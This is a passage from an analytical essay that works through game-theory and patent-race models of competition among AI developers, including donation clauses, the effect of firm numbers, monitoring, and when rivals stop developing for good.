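Suppose the winner must donate a share τ of its prize to good causes. Firms value donated money less than money they keep. Bova and colleagues measure the difference by a "donation enmity", *d*, which is 0 if a firm values a donation as much as its own profit and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. (They write *e* with a subscript for this.) If the winner's AI works, the winner gets 1 − τ*d* instead of 1. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) from the profits that the winner keeps and τ(1 − *d*) from the donations. The gap between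 winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*. Relative to what the winner now gets, the effective enmity is

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

The leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller effective enmity. In the earlier example, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 per cent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 even though it gives away half its prize, because it is much more likely to have a prize. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65 per cent would reduce the chance of disaster to zero.

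Bova and colleagues distinguish a clause that firms sign early, before they know who is ahead, from one they sign late. An early clause can guarantee total safety only if firms pledge the whole prize, because the race may turn out to be almost level. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 2, firms still gain from such a pledge if *d* is at most about 0.4. They usually accept a higher *d* when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. A late clause can be weaker and still work, but a leader far enough ahead to take all precautions has no reason to sign one.

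The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so a firm doesn't risk being the only one to give its profits away. Bova and colleagues find that once firms learn who is ahead, they would rather keep a clause agreed earlier than have none. But the temptation to break the promise is greatest after the race, when the winner has the money and no longer needs its rivals' restraint. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall may gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They assume in their payoffs that the winner pays, so their model can't show that firms would keep the promise without outside enforcement.

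### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models the trade-off as a budget problem in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm.

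They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. A much simpler contest shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* firms have equal budgets and each spends a share *a* on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its part of all spending on speed, and its AI works with probability 1 − *a*. A firm gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and otherwise 0. If a firm moves a small extra share δ of its budget into speed, its chance of winning rises by δ(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*a*), and each win is worth 1 − *a* on average. The move also lowers its expected payoff by δ/*n*, because its AI is more likely to fail if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when *a* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). A single firm would spend everything on safety. Two firms each spend a third of their budget on speed, five spend four-ninths, and the share approaches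 one half as more firms join. The chance of disaster in this contest equals that share, so it rises from 33 per cent with two firms to 44 per cent with five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI when the market is smaller than this and to lose from it when the market is larger, but they race even then. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

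Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that wins, every firm loses 5 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent. With *n* equal firms, each expects 0.8 × 10/*n* from the prize and an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 from doom, for a net expected value of 8/*n* − 1. This is positive with fewer than eight firms and negative with more. With ten, each firm expects −0.2. A firm that drops out while the other nine continue expects −1, because it gives up its chance of the prize but still bears the whole risk. All ten would prefer that nobody build AGI, which would give each 0, but none gains by leaving alone. The threshold would be below eight if extra firms also made doom more likely.

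The example assumes that one firm's departure doesn't make the others safer. If the tenth firm's participation raised the chance of doom from 20 per cent to more than a third, the firm would do better to stay out. A firm that says its restraint would change nothing is therefore making an empirical claim about how much danger it adds.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a different kind of model, in which timing matters. He uses it to explain why the United States and China invest in AGI despite acknowledging the danger. He finds that each undervalues waiting because it sees coming second as a threat to its existence. He cites the closure of safety teams at major AI laboratories as evidence that developers minimize precautions to move faster. This is weak support for the model, since a company can close a team for many reasons.

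### Why more resources can help or harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI. The extra resources lower the chance of doom if AGI arrives when the market is smaller than the critical size, and raise it when the market is larger.

The change of sign probably has to do with how firms value an earlier arrival of AGI. When they expect to gain from AGI, impatience is one reason they spend on speed instead of safety. Firms with ample resources will get there soon anyway, so impatience matters less and they can put more into safety. When firms expect to lose from AGI, impatience makes them spend less on speed, because a loss hurts less the later it comes. But this restraint is weaker for well-funded firms, which have little time to gain by delaying, while their wish to beat their rivals is as strong as ever.

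If this is right, limits on computing power could backfire in an industry of a few firms and help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest so they can pay for both safety and capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a cautious public AGI project, which could encourage private firms to take more care. A government would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size to apply any of this advice, and that depends on how bad doom would be and how likely it is.

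### Putting numbers on the pull of the prize

Developers may race because they want to win or because they bear only part of the danger they create. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two reasons. In the model, each of *N* laboratories chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, while the share for safety research stays at 5 per cent. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before AI reaches each new level of capability. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

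Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule that maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff, the answer is *r*, the monthly discount rate. For a laboratory in a race, it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. The term *Nr* appears because each laboratory counts only one *N*th of the danger from its own speed, and the rest of the formula comes from the contest for the prize. In Gan's main example, with three laboratories, a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points under a common rule and by 8.3 points in a race. The racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent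 chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance.

These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets κ so that the laboratories race at the speed he has assumed. The split between the two causes also depends on the order in which he removes them. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if he removes it first, but only 39 per cent if he removes it second.

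Gan's results support claim 4, on the number of developers, with a qualification. In his model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 with three and 81 with four. These figures assume that extra laboratories add no danger at a given speed. If each extra laboratory does add its own danger, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which go up to five laboratories.

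Gan argues that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This seems to contradict the result on public information in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that know they are level take no precautions. The results differ because those teams can still win by skimping on precautions, whereas in Gan's open-source case each laboratory's research moves all of them forward together. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, which would bring back part of the contest.

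The models also give different results for restraint by a single firm. According to the Harris School, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that a small step back by one laboratory can make its rivals slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. In his main example, rivals don't respond to a small step and slow down only partly after a larger one. Amodei's hope that a responsible company can raise standards by example therefore depends on a favourable prize structure as well as a credible commitment.

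Rules on safety alone also lose some of their effect. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, but the laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects it to leave the pace of development unchanged for a similar reason.

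### A pact that nobody can watch

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The same is true in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose that both teams agree to take all precautions. The runner-up gets 0.5 if it keeps the agreement, but almost 0.8 if it cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and overtakes the leader.

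The runner-up gains only because the leader can't respond. If the leader could see that the runner-up had cut safety before either AI was finished, it could cut its own safety slightly and be ahead again. The runner-up might then cut further, and the leader would follow until the leader's safety was down to 0.4, where the runner-up would get 0.2. A runner-up that foresaw this would keep the agreement, which gives it 0.5, unless it could finish its AI before the leader noticed the cut.

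Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium in practice by gradually cutting safety in response to one another. But teams that can respond to one another's cuts could also hold back only as long as the others do, and a model in which each team chooses once cannot represent this. Gan's model likewise limits each laboratory to one research share for the whole period. Neither model can test claim 5, because both exclude the monitoring and responses that might sustain an agreement without outside enforcement.

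Watching a rival doesn't guarantee restraint either. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that start out safe and level with each other will race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the danger is low enough and they discount the future heavily enough.

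## What patent-race models predict about who keeps racing

Unlike the teams in the previous section's contests, real developers can drop out, and the economics of patent races helps explain when they would. In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to make an invention gets the exclusive right to it. The classic models don't include danger, but they show how a firm's effort depends on how many rivals it has, how close they are and how soon it learns what they are doing. We can therefore use them to test claim 1, that racing is each developer's best reply whatever the others do, and claim 4, that more developers and closer contests make matters worse.

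### A race without memory

In the simplest patent race, a firm whose research effort is *x* has a chance *x* per unit of time of making the invention. This is a hazard rate, like the one for disaster. The race is "memoryless" because a firm's chance depends only on its present effort, not on how long it has been trying.

The invention is worth *V* to the firm that makes it first and nothing to the others. If firm *i*'s effort is *x*ᵢ and all the firms' efforts sum to *X*, the probability that no firm has won by time *t* is e^(−*Xt*). Adding up firm *i*'s chances of winning at every date, and discounting at rate *r*, gives an expected prize of *x*ᵢ*V*/(*r* + *X*).

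Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm pay for all its research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's paper, have each firm pay a running cost until somebody succeeds. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, puts the two models into the same notation. If *c*(*x*) is the cost of effort *x*, and any fixed cost of entry is left aside, firm *i*'s expected payoff is

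*x*ᵢ*V*/(*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*ᵢ) in Loury's model, and

(*x*ᵢ*V* − *c*(*x*ᵢ))/(*r* + *X*) in Lee and Wilde's.

This small difference reverses the effect of an extra rival on each firm's effort. The table shows the equilibrium for a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a cost of *x*²/2.

| Firms | Effort per firm, one-off cost | Effort per firm, running cost | Average years to invention, one-off cost | Average years to invention, running cost |
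|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

With a one-off cost, an extra rival lowers a firm's chance of winning the prize without making its research cheaper, so the firm spends less on research. With a running cost, a firm that succeeds gains the prize, worth 1, but gives up its place in the race, which is worth 0.30 with one rival and 0.11 with four. Succeeding now is therefore worth 0.70 more than carrying on against one rival and 0.89 more than carrying on against four, so a firm with more rivals works harder to succeed sooner.

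A firm can work harder and still spend less in total. In the running-cost example, a firm's average spending over the whole race falls from 0.17 with two firms to 0.09 with five, because the race ends sooner.

It isn't obvious which kind of cost fits AI better. A data centre ordered years ahead resembles Loury's one-off cost, while salaries and electricity resemble Lee and Wilde's running cost. Vickers also combines the two, with firms buying equipment at the start and paying researchers until somebody succeeds. He finds that more rivals could then either raise or lower a firm's effort.

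In both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's, the invention arrives sooner when more firms compete, even where each firm reduces its own effort. If faster progress is more dangerous, this supports the part of claim 4 about the number of developers. It also means that a developer that sees itself or a rival slow down as more developers enter can't conclude that the race as a whole is slowing.

### Effort over time, and rewards for imitators

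*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets each firm vary its effort until a final date, when the firms abandon the project. A firm may base its effort on how much knowledge each firm has accumulated, but in equilibrium it ignores this information and could just as well fix its schedule of effort in advance. This is because research is still memoryless, so a firm that has failed so far is in the same position as one that has just begun.

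In Reinganum's equilibrium, effort rises as the final date approaches. Vickers traces this rise to two modelling choices, so it is not a general prediction that races intensify. Reinganum sets a final date, and discounts the firms' costs but not the prize, so the prize grows relative to the cost of pursuing it. When Vickers discounts both and moves the final date further and further into the future, effort becomes constant and equals that in Lee and Wilde's model.

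Reinganum's treatment of imitators matters more for AI. If only the winner earns anything, more rivals raise each firm's effort, as in Lee and Wilde's model. If imitators also earn something, every firm makes less effort, because the gap between winning and losing is smaller. In one of her examples, the inventor and its imitators split the market equally. If the invention would be worth *P* to a single seller, each firm earns 0.44*P* when there are two firms and 0.11*P* when there are five. Here more rivals lower each firm's effort, even though firms pay for research as they go. A developer whose competitors can match its model within months is closer to the inventor in this example than to a winner with a perfect patent.

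As Vickers points out, none of these three models is properly a race. Nobody can be ahead in a memoryless contest, so the models predict nothing about close finishes or laggards.

### How a small lead can end the race

A firm can be ahead only if its past research improves its present chances. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of success rises with experience. (Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the two 2026 models of AI races.) The firms are identical except that one started earlier. At every moment, each firm either continues its research at a fixed rate or drops out for good. The prize is large enough that a firm researching alone would expect a profit, but two firms that started from nothing and raced to the end would each expect a loss.

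In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the late starter drops out immediately, however small the leader's head start, which economists call preemption. The proof works backwards. If both firms kept going, each would gain experience, and the leader would be first to reach the level at which staying in is profitable even against a rival that never quits. From then on the leader would certainly stay, so the follower would expect a loss and drop out. Just before that point, the leader would have no reason to quit, since its rival would soon be gone. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the start.

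The follower leaves even though it might have been almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery, because it can never become the favourite. Announcing that it will never quit would be an empty threat, like lab B's in the first section.

These payoffs resemble the game of chicken, except that the head start determines which firm gives way. Claim 1 is false in this model, because a firm that was sure its rival would never quit would do better to drop out.

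Claim 1 holds if the prize is so large that both firms would profit even if they raced each other to the end. Each firm then stays in whatever the other does, so a head start drives nobody out. We should therefore expect laggards to keep racing if winning at AI is worth almost any expense, and most of them to leave if the market can support only one leading developer.

### A follower that gives up

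Fudenberg and colleagues also solve a race in which firms can choose their speed. A small example with invented numbers shows how falling behind can discourage a firm. Two labs must each complete a fixed number of steps. In every period, a lab can rest, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 3. It learns its rival's choice only after the period ends. The first lab to finish gets 20. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance.

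Suppose the leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can tie by taking two, for an expected payoff of 10 − 3 = 7. If the leader takes two steps, it wins outright, and a follower that also took two loses 3. Neither lab does well by being predictable. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would drop out and the money spent on the extra step would be wasted, but if the leader never did, the follower would catch up.

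In equilibrium, the leader takes one step rather than two with probability 0.3. The follower's expected gain from chasing is then 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0, the same as from dropping out. The follower drops out with probability 0.8, which makes the leader equally willing to take one step or two.

Now suppose the leader has two steps to go and the follower has four. The follower can take at most two steps, at a cost of 3. If the leader takes only one, the follower is still one step behind, in the position that is worth nothing on average. It has spent 3 to get there, so it does better to drop out at once. The leader then finishes one step at a time and keeps 18 of the 20.

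If the labs are level with two steps to go, each takes both steps at once and has an expected payoff of 7. Each would expect 8 if both took one step at a time, but either could then win outright by taking two. Claim 3, that racing goes past the point all would choose together, is therefore true of level rivals in this example, although only money is at stake.

A larger prize lengthens the final stretch over which tied labs race at full speed, and it makes a lab that is one step behind more willing to chase. It doesn't make a lab that is two steps behind more willing to chase, because in this race that lab can't catch up before the leader can react, however hard it tries.

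### How followers get back in

The firm one step behind had a chance only because the leader couldn't see its effort in time. Fudenberg and colleagues call it leapfrogging when a firm that is behind becomes the favourite. If they halve the period, so that firms see each other's effort twice as often, a follower stays in only if it is at most half a step behind. As the detection lag shrinks to zero, every follower drops out.

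Transparency therefore slows this race by discouraging the firm that is behind. A leader that can see every challenge as it begins can go slowly until one appears. Transparency works differently in races where a disaster would hurt every firm, because there a firm watches for signs that its rival has stopped. If regulators required AI developers to disclose their progress, the weaker ones might conclude that they can't catch up.

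A follower can also overtake the leader through luck. Fudenberg and colleagues divide a race into two stages, the first of which ends with a preliminary invention that everyone can see. If the firm that is behind makes this invention first, it becomes the favourite and may drive out the former leader. Two firms may therefore compete throughout the first stage even though both would lose money if they raced to the end. Depending on the costs and the chances of success, the follower leaves at once, leaves later if neither firm has succeeded, or stays unless the leader completes the first stage early.

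If AI advances through separate breakthroughs that depend partly on luck, today's lead may not last, so laggards have good reason to continue. If it advances mainly through steady spending on computing power, a visible lead should discourage laggards more.

### Keener rivals and rivals who only want to block

Who gives up depends on more than distance. In a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, which Vickers describes in full in his thesis, two firms take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. The firms may differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are, how efficiently they turn money into progress and how far they have to go. In most positions, one firm gives up and the other proceeds at the pace it would choose if it were alone. In the rest, the firm that moves first spends enough to put itself safely ahead. These contested positions disappear as the interval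 between moves shrinks.

A firm that is behind can still outlast its rival. Suppose progress rises with the square root of the rate of spending and both firms discount the future equally. Vickers's equations then imply that a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can be up to twice as far from the finish and still win, provided the prize is worth pursuing from that distance. A trailing firm backed by a determined government could therefore outlast a leader that cares only about profit.

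Vickers also considers a firm whose main aim is to stop its rival from winning, such as a monopolist that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. This aim gives the firm an extra advantage. The monopolist may do no research because the invention itself is too costly to pursue, yet its rival still doesn't try, because the monopolist would respond to any attempt by completing the invention first.

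Amodei's stated objection to a pause is partly that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first. In Vickers's model, that aim alone doesn't require a country to race if it can see a rival's advance and overtake the rival in time. This condition is demanding, and the model meets it by assuming that each side sees every move, that chance plays no part and, in this version, that nobody discounts the future.

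### Level rivals try hardest

In the turn-taking model, a beaten firm makes no effort, partly because the model has no randomness. Harris and Vickers studied races with uncertainty in a 1987 paper, but Vickers had already solved one, a tug-of-war, in his thesis. The first firm to get a given number of stages ahead wins the prize. As in Lee and Wilde's model, each firm's effort determines its chance per unit of time of completing the next stage. The cost of effort *x* is again *x*²/2.

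The table follows from Vickers's solution. It shows each firm's effort before either has won, as a percentage of that firm's effort when the two are level.

| Leader's advantage in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

The leader always tries harder than the follower. A firm that takes a one-stage lead works as hard as before, while the follower halves its effort. If winning takes a lead of three stages, a firm that is one stage ahead wins 81 per cent of the time and a firm that is two ahead wins 96 per cent. If both firms always made the same effort, those chances would be 67 and 83 per cent.

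These results support the part of claim 4 about closeness, since combined effort falls by a quarter when one firm gets one stage ahead and by more than two-thirds when it gets two ahead. They also fit Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead gives the leader time. But Vickers leaves out discounting, so a leader with no rival would be in no hurry, which exaggerates how much a leader relaxes. He also studies a race to complete a fixed number of stages, where firms try hardest when they are close together and near the end. If the last stages of AI development are the most dangerous, level rivals would be going fastest when the danger is greatest.

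Claim 4 still needs a qualification. With immediate monitoring and no leapfrogging, even a tiny lead can end the contest, so two firms can be very close without racing. These models predict neck-and-neck racing between rivals that are level, or between close rivals that could still change places. For other rivals, they predict a follower that drops out early or makes only a weak effort to catch up, or a leader that goes at its own pace.

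### If disaster is shared and there is no finishing line

Firms in these models drop out because racing costs money and second place usually pays nothing, not because the technology is dangerous. When a follower gives up, the leader still completes the invention, so the models can explain why a race shrinks to one developer but not why the last developer would stop.

The risk of a shared disaster would also change the follower's decision. A firm can limit its losses by leaving a patent race, but a developer that leaves an AI race can still be harmed by what its rivals build, as in the contest modeled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared hazard is what distinguishes their work from the older literature.

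Another difficulty is that AI development has no finishing line. Developers earn money from each new model, and a company with the second-best model still has customers. Fudenberg and Koh build this into *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a firm's profit at any moment is e^(α*A* − β*B*), with *A* its own capability, *B* its rival's, and α larger than β. An extra unit of capability raises a firm's profit by the same percentage whether it is ahead or far behind, and development costs nothing directly. A follower therefore never has to consider whether it can still win. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower races to catch up while the leader at some point waits, which is the reverse of what happens in a patent race.

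This reply is a good argument against applying the 1980s results to AI unchanged, but it depends on costs as well as income. If each new model costs more than the last, a laggard's sales might no longer pay for the next one. The laggard would then drop out for much the same reason as the follower in the example. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't run out of money this way.

The reply also creates a problem for the arms-race argument. Someone who believes, with President Trump, that "whoever wins AI, wins" is describing a race with a finishing line and has to explain why laggards don't give up. They may keep going because the prize is so large, because they hope to leapfrog the leader, or because they believe rivals can't see what they are doing. Someone who believes that AI pays along the way doesn't need such an explanation, but on that view falling behind means losing income rather than total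 defeat, so there is less to lose by slowing down.

Vickers's thesis includes a model in which two firms compete for one invention after another, a case between a single prize and continuous profit. When the firms compete fiercely for customers, one can become increasingly dominant, because the leader has more to gain from the next invention than the laggard. When competition for customers is milder, the laggard can have more to gain, and the lead may change hands repeatedly. If AI developers come to sell near-identical products and undercut one another on price, this model suggests the leader will pull away.

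## Stopping for good when rivals see it at once, late, or not at all

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give the last developer a reason to stop, which the patent-race models lack. In their model, two firms raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance, and each has to decide when to stop developing for good.

Both firms start level and advance at the same fixed speed, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent developing. A firm that stops can't restart, an assumption Fudenberg and Koh justify by the cost of rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organization. It keeps earning from the technology it has, but its profits shrink if its rival keeps advancing. The hazard rate depends only on the frontier, so a firm that stops alone still faces the full danger until its rival stops too.

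### When a lone firm would stop

A firm whose rival has stopped continues until the hazard rate equals the percentage growth rate of its profits. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of future profits.

When a firm stops depends on the percentage by which better technology raises its profits, not on how large those profits are. If AI were ten times as profitable at every level of technology, the firm would stop at the same point. In an example where better technology lowers production costs, Fudenberg and Koh find that a larger market even makes firms stop sooner. Firms in a large market already earn good margins, so a further cut in costs adds a smaller percentage to their profits.

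### Why the race has a ceiling

Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling for the race as the level at which a firm would stop if its rival were equally advanced and never went further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier doesn't pass this ceiling in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof works backwards from the ceiling. If only one firm is still active there, it stops, because the hazard now outweighs the growth of its profits. When both are active, each knows that if it stops, the other will be the only active firm and will stop too. Stopping therefore gives it the payoff from a joint stop. Continuing would be worse even in the best case, where its rival makes no further progress. A rival that kept going would also erode the firm's profits and prolong the danger. So at least one firm stops at the ceiling, and the other follows immediately.

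The same reasoning applies to more than two firms. Each firm knows that if it stops, the remaining firms will see it, that they will also see the next firm stop, and so on until only one firm is left, which prefers to stop.

The argument holds only if the hazard eventually catches up with profit growth. If the hazard stays constant below the rate of profit growth, there is no ceiling, and the race doesn't end even with perfect observation.

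Fudenberg and Koh also show that the frontier always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting level. They call this the stopping point of a monopolist, although the firm still gains customers at its rival's expense. Claim 3 uses a different baseline, the level the two firms would choose together.

### How far competition carries the frontier

One of the examples in *Racing to Ruin* is a "score contest", in which better technology both enlarges a firm's prize and wins it a larger share of the market. Firm 1, at level *x*₁, earns a profit proportional to

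e^(0.3*x*₁) × e^(*x*₁)/(e^(*x*₁) + e^(*x*₂)),

where *x*₂ is its rival's level. The second factor is its market share, and the hazard rate at frontier *t* is 0.2e^(0.4*t*).

When the firms are level, a firm that advances alone raises its profits at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 coming from the larger prize and 0.5 from customers it takes from its rival. The ceiling is the level at which the hazard reaches 0.8, about 3.47. The floor is about 1.91. If both firms advance together, their shares stay at one half and their profits grow at only 0.3, so they would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.3, at a level of about 1.01.

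The table shows the outcomes when both firms stop at each of these levels, with a discount rate of 0.1. Each firm's expected value is in units of its initial profit per unit of time.

| Both firms stop at | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the start) | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1.01 (joint optimum) | 22% | 10.5 |
| 1.91 (floor) | 44% | 10.1 |
| 3.47 (ceiling) | 78% | 7.3 |

Claim 3 holds here in every equilibrium, because even the floor lies beyond the joint optimum. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the firms go all the way to the ceiling in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if a firm does better by stopping there than by stopping first at any earlier level. The score contest meets that condition, so the firms reach the ceiling and both end up worse off than if neither had started, even though each sees everything the other does.

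If one firm stops at 1.01 to set an example, its rival carries on to about 2.34. By then the first firm's market share has fallen to 21 per cent and the chance of disaster has reached 54 per cent. Stopping early makes disaster less likely than a race to the ceiling would, but it leaves the firm that stopped with an expected value of about 3.8, compared with about 14.1 for its rival.

Claim 5 is therefore true of an agreement to stop at 1.01. Even if inspectors confirmed that one firm had stopped, the other would continue, because a firm that has stopped for good cannot retaliate. The firms would stop at 3.47 without enforcement.

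The two-by-two game between the firms changes as the technology advances. Up to 1.01 they are in Deadlock, since both would rather advance together than stop together. From there to the ceiling they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Beyond the ceiling they would be in a stag hunt, and one firm's visible stop would make the other stop too, just as lab A's visible halt stopped lab B when racing alone was worth 4. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a coordination problem may disagree only about how far it has gone.

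### Steeper contests and more firms

The gap between the joint optimum and the ceiling comes from competition for market share. If technology had no effect on shares, both firms would stop at 1.01 on their own. If shares were twice as sensitive to technology as in the example, the ceiling would rise to about 4.68.

In such a steep contest, the firms need not stop together. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which one firm is expected to stop first and chooses its best stopping point, knowing how its rival will respond. With the doubled sensitivity, the first firm stops at about 3.9 and its rival at about 4.2. The first firm benefits from stopping a little early because its rival, once safely ahead, has less to gain from going further. The risk of disaster is about 88 per cent, still higher than in the original contest.

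Extra firms also raise the ceiling, because each firm has more of the market left to win. One of five equal firms can take four-fifths of the market from its rivals, compared with half for one of two equal firms. If five firms divide the market by the same formula, the ceiling rises from 3.47 to 4.26, and the disaster risk at the ceiling rises from 78 to 89 per cent. This supports claim 4, even though only the most advanced firm creates danger in this model.

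The gap can be much narrower. In a version of the example with production costs and a constant hazard of 0.5, the floor is 0.511 and the ceiling is 0.588, which puts the risk of disaster between 23 and 25 per cent. But two firms that had to stop together would do best not to begin, so a narrow range of equilibria doesn't mean that competition does little harm.

### What "at once" means

Continuous time has no next moment in which to respond, so a model has to define what it means for a firm to react at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm plans when to stop if its rival is still active, and how to respond to each date on which the rival might stop. A firm can't base its decision at a given instant on its rival's decision at that same instant. But once the rival has stopped, the firm follows its planned response, which may be to stop on the same date.

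They then show that as the delay shrinks, a firm's payoff from stopping slightly after its rival approaches its payoff from stopping at the same time. An instantaneous response is therefore the limit of ever faster reactions, and neither firm has to foresee the other's choice.

The limit matters because a firm that stops is at a disadvantage until its rival reacts. Suppose one unit of time is a year and a firm in the score contest stops at the ceiling. If its rival takes a week to react, the firm loses about 2.5 per cent of its value, because the hazard continues at 0.8 a year and its profits shrink at 0.5 a year. If both firms race on for that week, each loses only about 1 per cent. The proof works because an instantaneous response removes the loss from stopping first but not the loss from racing on.

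For AI developers, the assumption requires a developer to learn that its rival has stopped, believe that the stop is permanent, and halt its own work before the delay harms the rival. A public announcement might tell the developer about the stop without convincing it that the stop is permanent.

Whether a rival believes that a firm has stopped matters more early in the race than at the ceiling. A firm at the ceiling gains nothing by faking a stop, because once its rival has stopped, the firm wants to stop too. Earlier in the race, a firm could gain by faking. If its rival believed it had stopped at 1.01, the rival would stop at 2.34 instead of 3.47, and the firm could then overtake it.

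### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random lag. News arrives at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't be sure whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

They work this out for a simple case. A firm's profits grow at rate *a* as its own technology advances and shrink at rate *b* as its rival's does. The hazard is constant at *h*, which is greater than *a*, so the firms are at the ceiling from the start. Under perfect observation both would stop at once. With a discount rate of *r*, the possible outcomes have these values per unit of current profit:

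- 1/*r* if both stop now
- 1/(*r* + *h* − *a* + *b*) if both race forever
- 1/(*r* + *h* + *b*) if one stops and the other never finds out

With *r* = 0.1, *h* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, the values are 10 for a joint stop, 1.18 for racing and 0.74 for stopping unnoticed. A firm that stops first starts out in the position worth 0.74 and moves to a safe one if the news reaches its rival before disaster strikes. Its expected value is

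0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35),

where 1.35 is *r* + *h* + *b*. This equals the value of racing when ω is

*ra*/(*h* − *a* + *b*) = 1/15.

If news travels more slowly than that, racing forever is an equilibrium. Each firm expects that if it stopped, its rival would keep racing until the news arrived, which would be too late to make stopping worthwhile. But both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so endless racing isn't inevitable and claim 2 fails even here.

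The threshold is low in this example. At a news rate of 1/15, rivals learn of the stop after 15 units of time on average, while disaster strikes after one unit on average. The news has only a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping alone is still as good as racing, because racing is worth very little and a joint stop is worth a lot.

Fudenberg and Koh don't tie their unit of time to the calendar. If it is a year, an average lag below five years rules out endless racing at these values of *r*, *a* and *b*, for any hazard above *a*. If a rival's progress did much less harm to profits, with *b* at 0.05, the lag might have to be under a year. A larger *b* allows a longer lag because a firm that races forever suffers from its rival's progress forever, whereas a firm that stops suffers only until the rival learns that it has stopped. For the same reason, a more dangerous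 technology makes a unilateral stop more attractive. Slow news alone therefore seems unlikely to cause an endless race between developers that watch each other closely.

### Waiting for the other to go first

When news travels faster than the threshold, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in this example, but each firm would still rather stop second. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both firms and each hopes the other will stop first.

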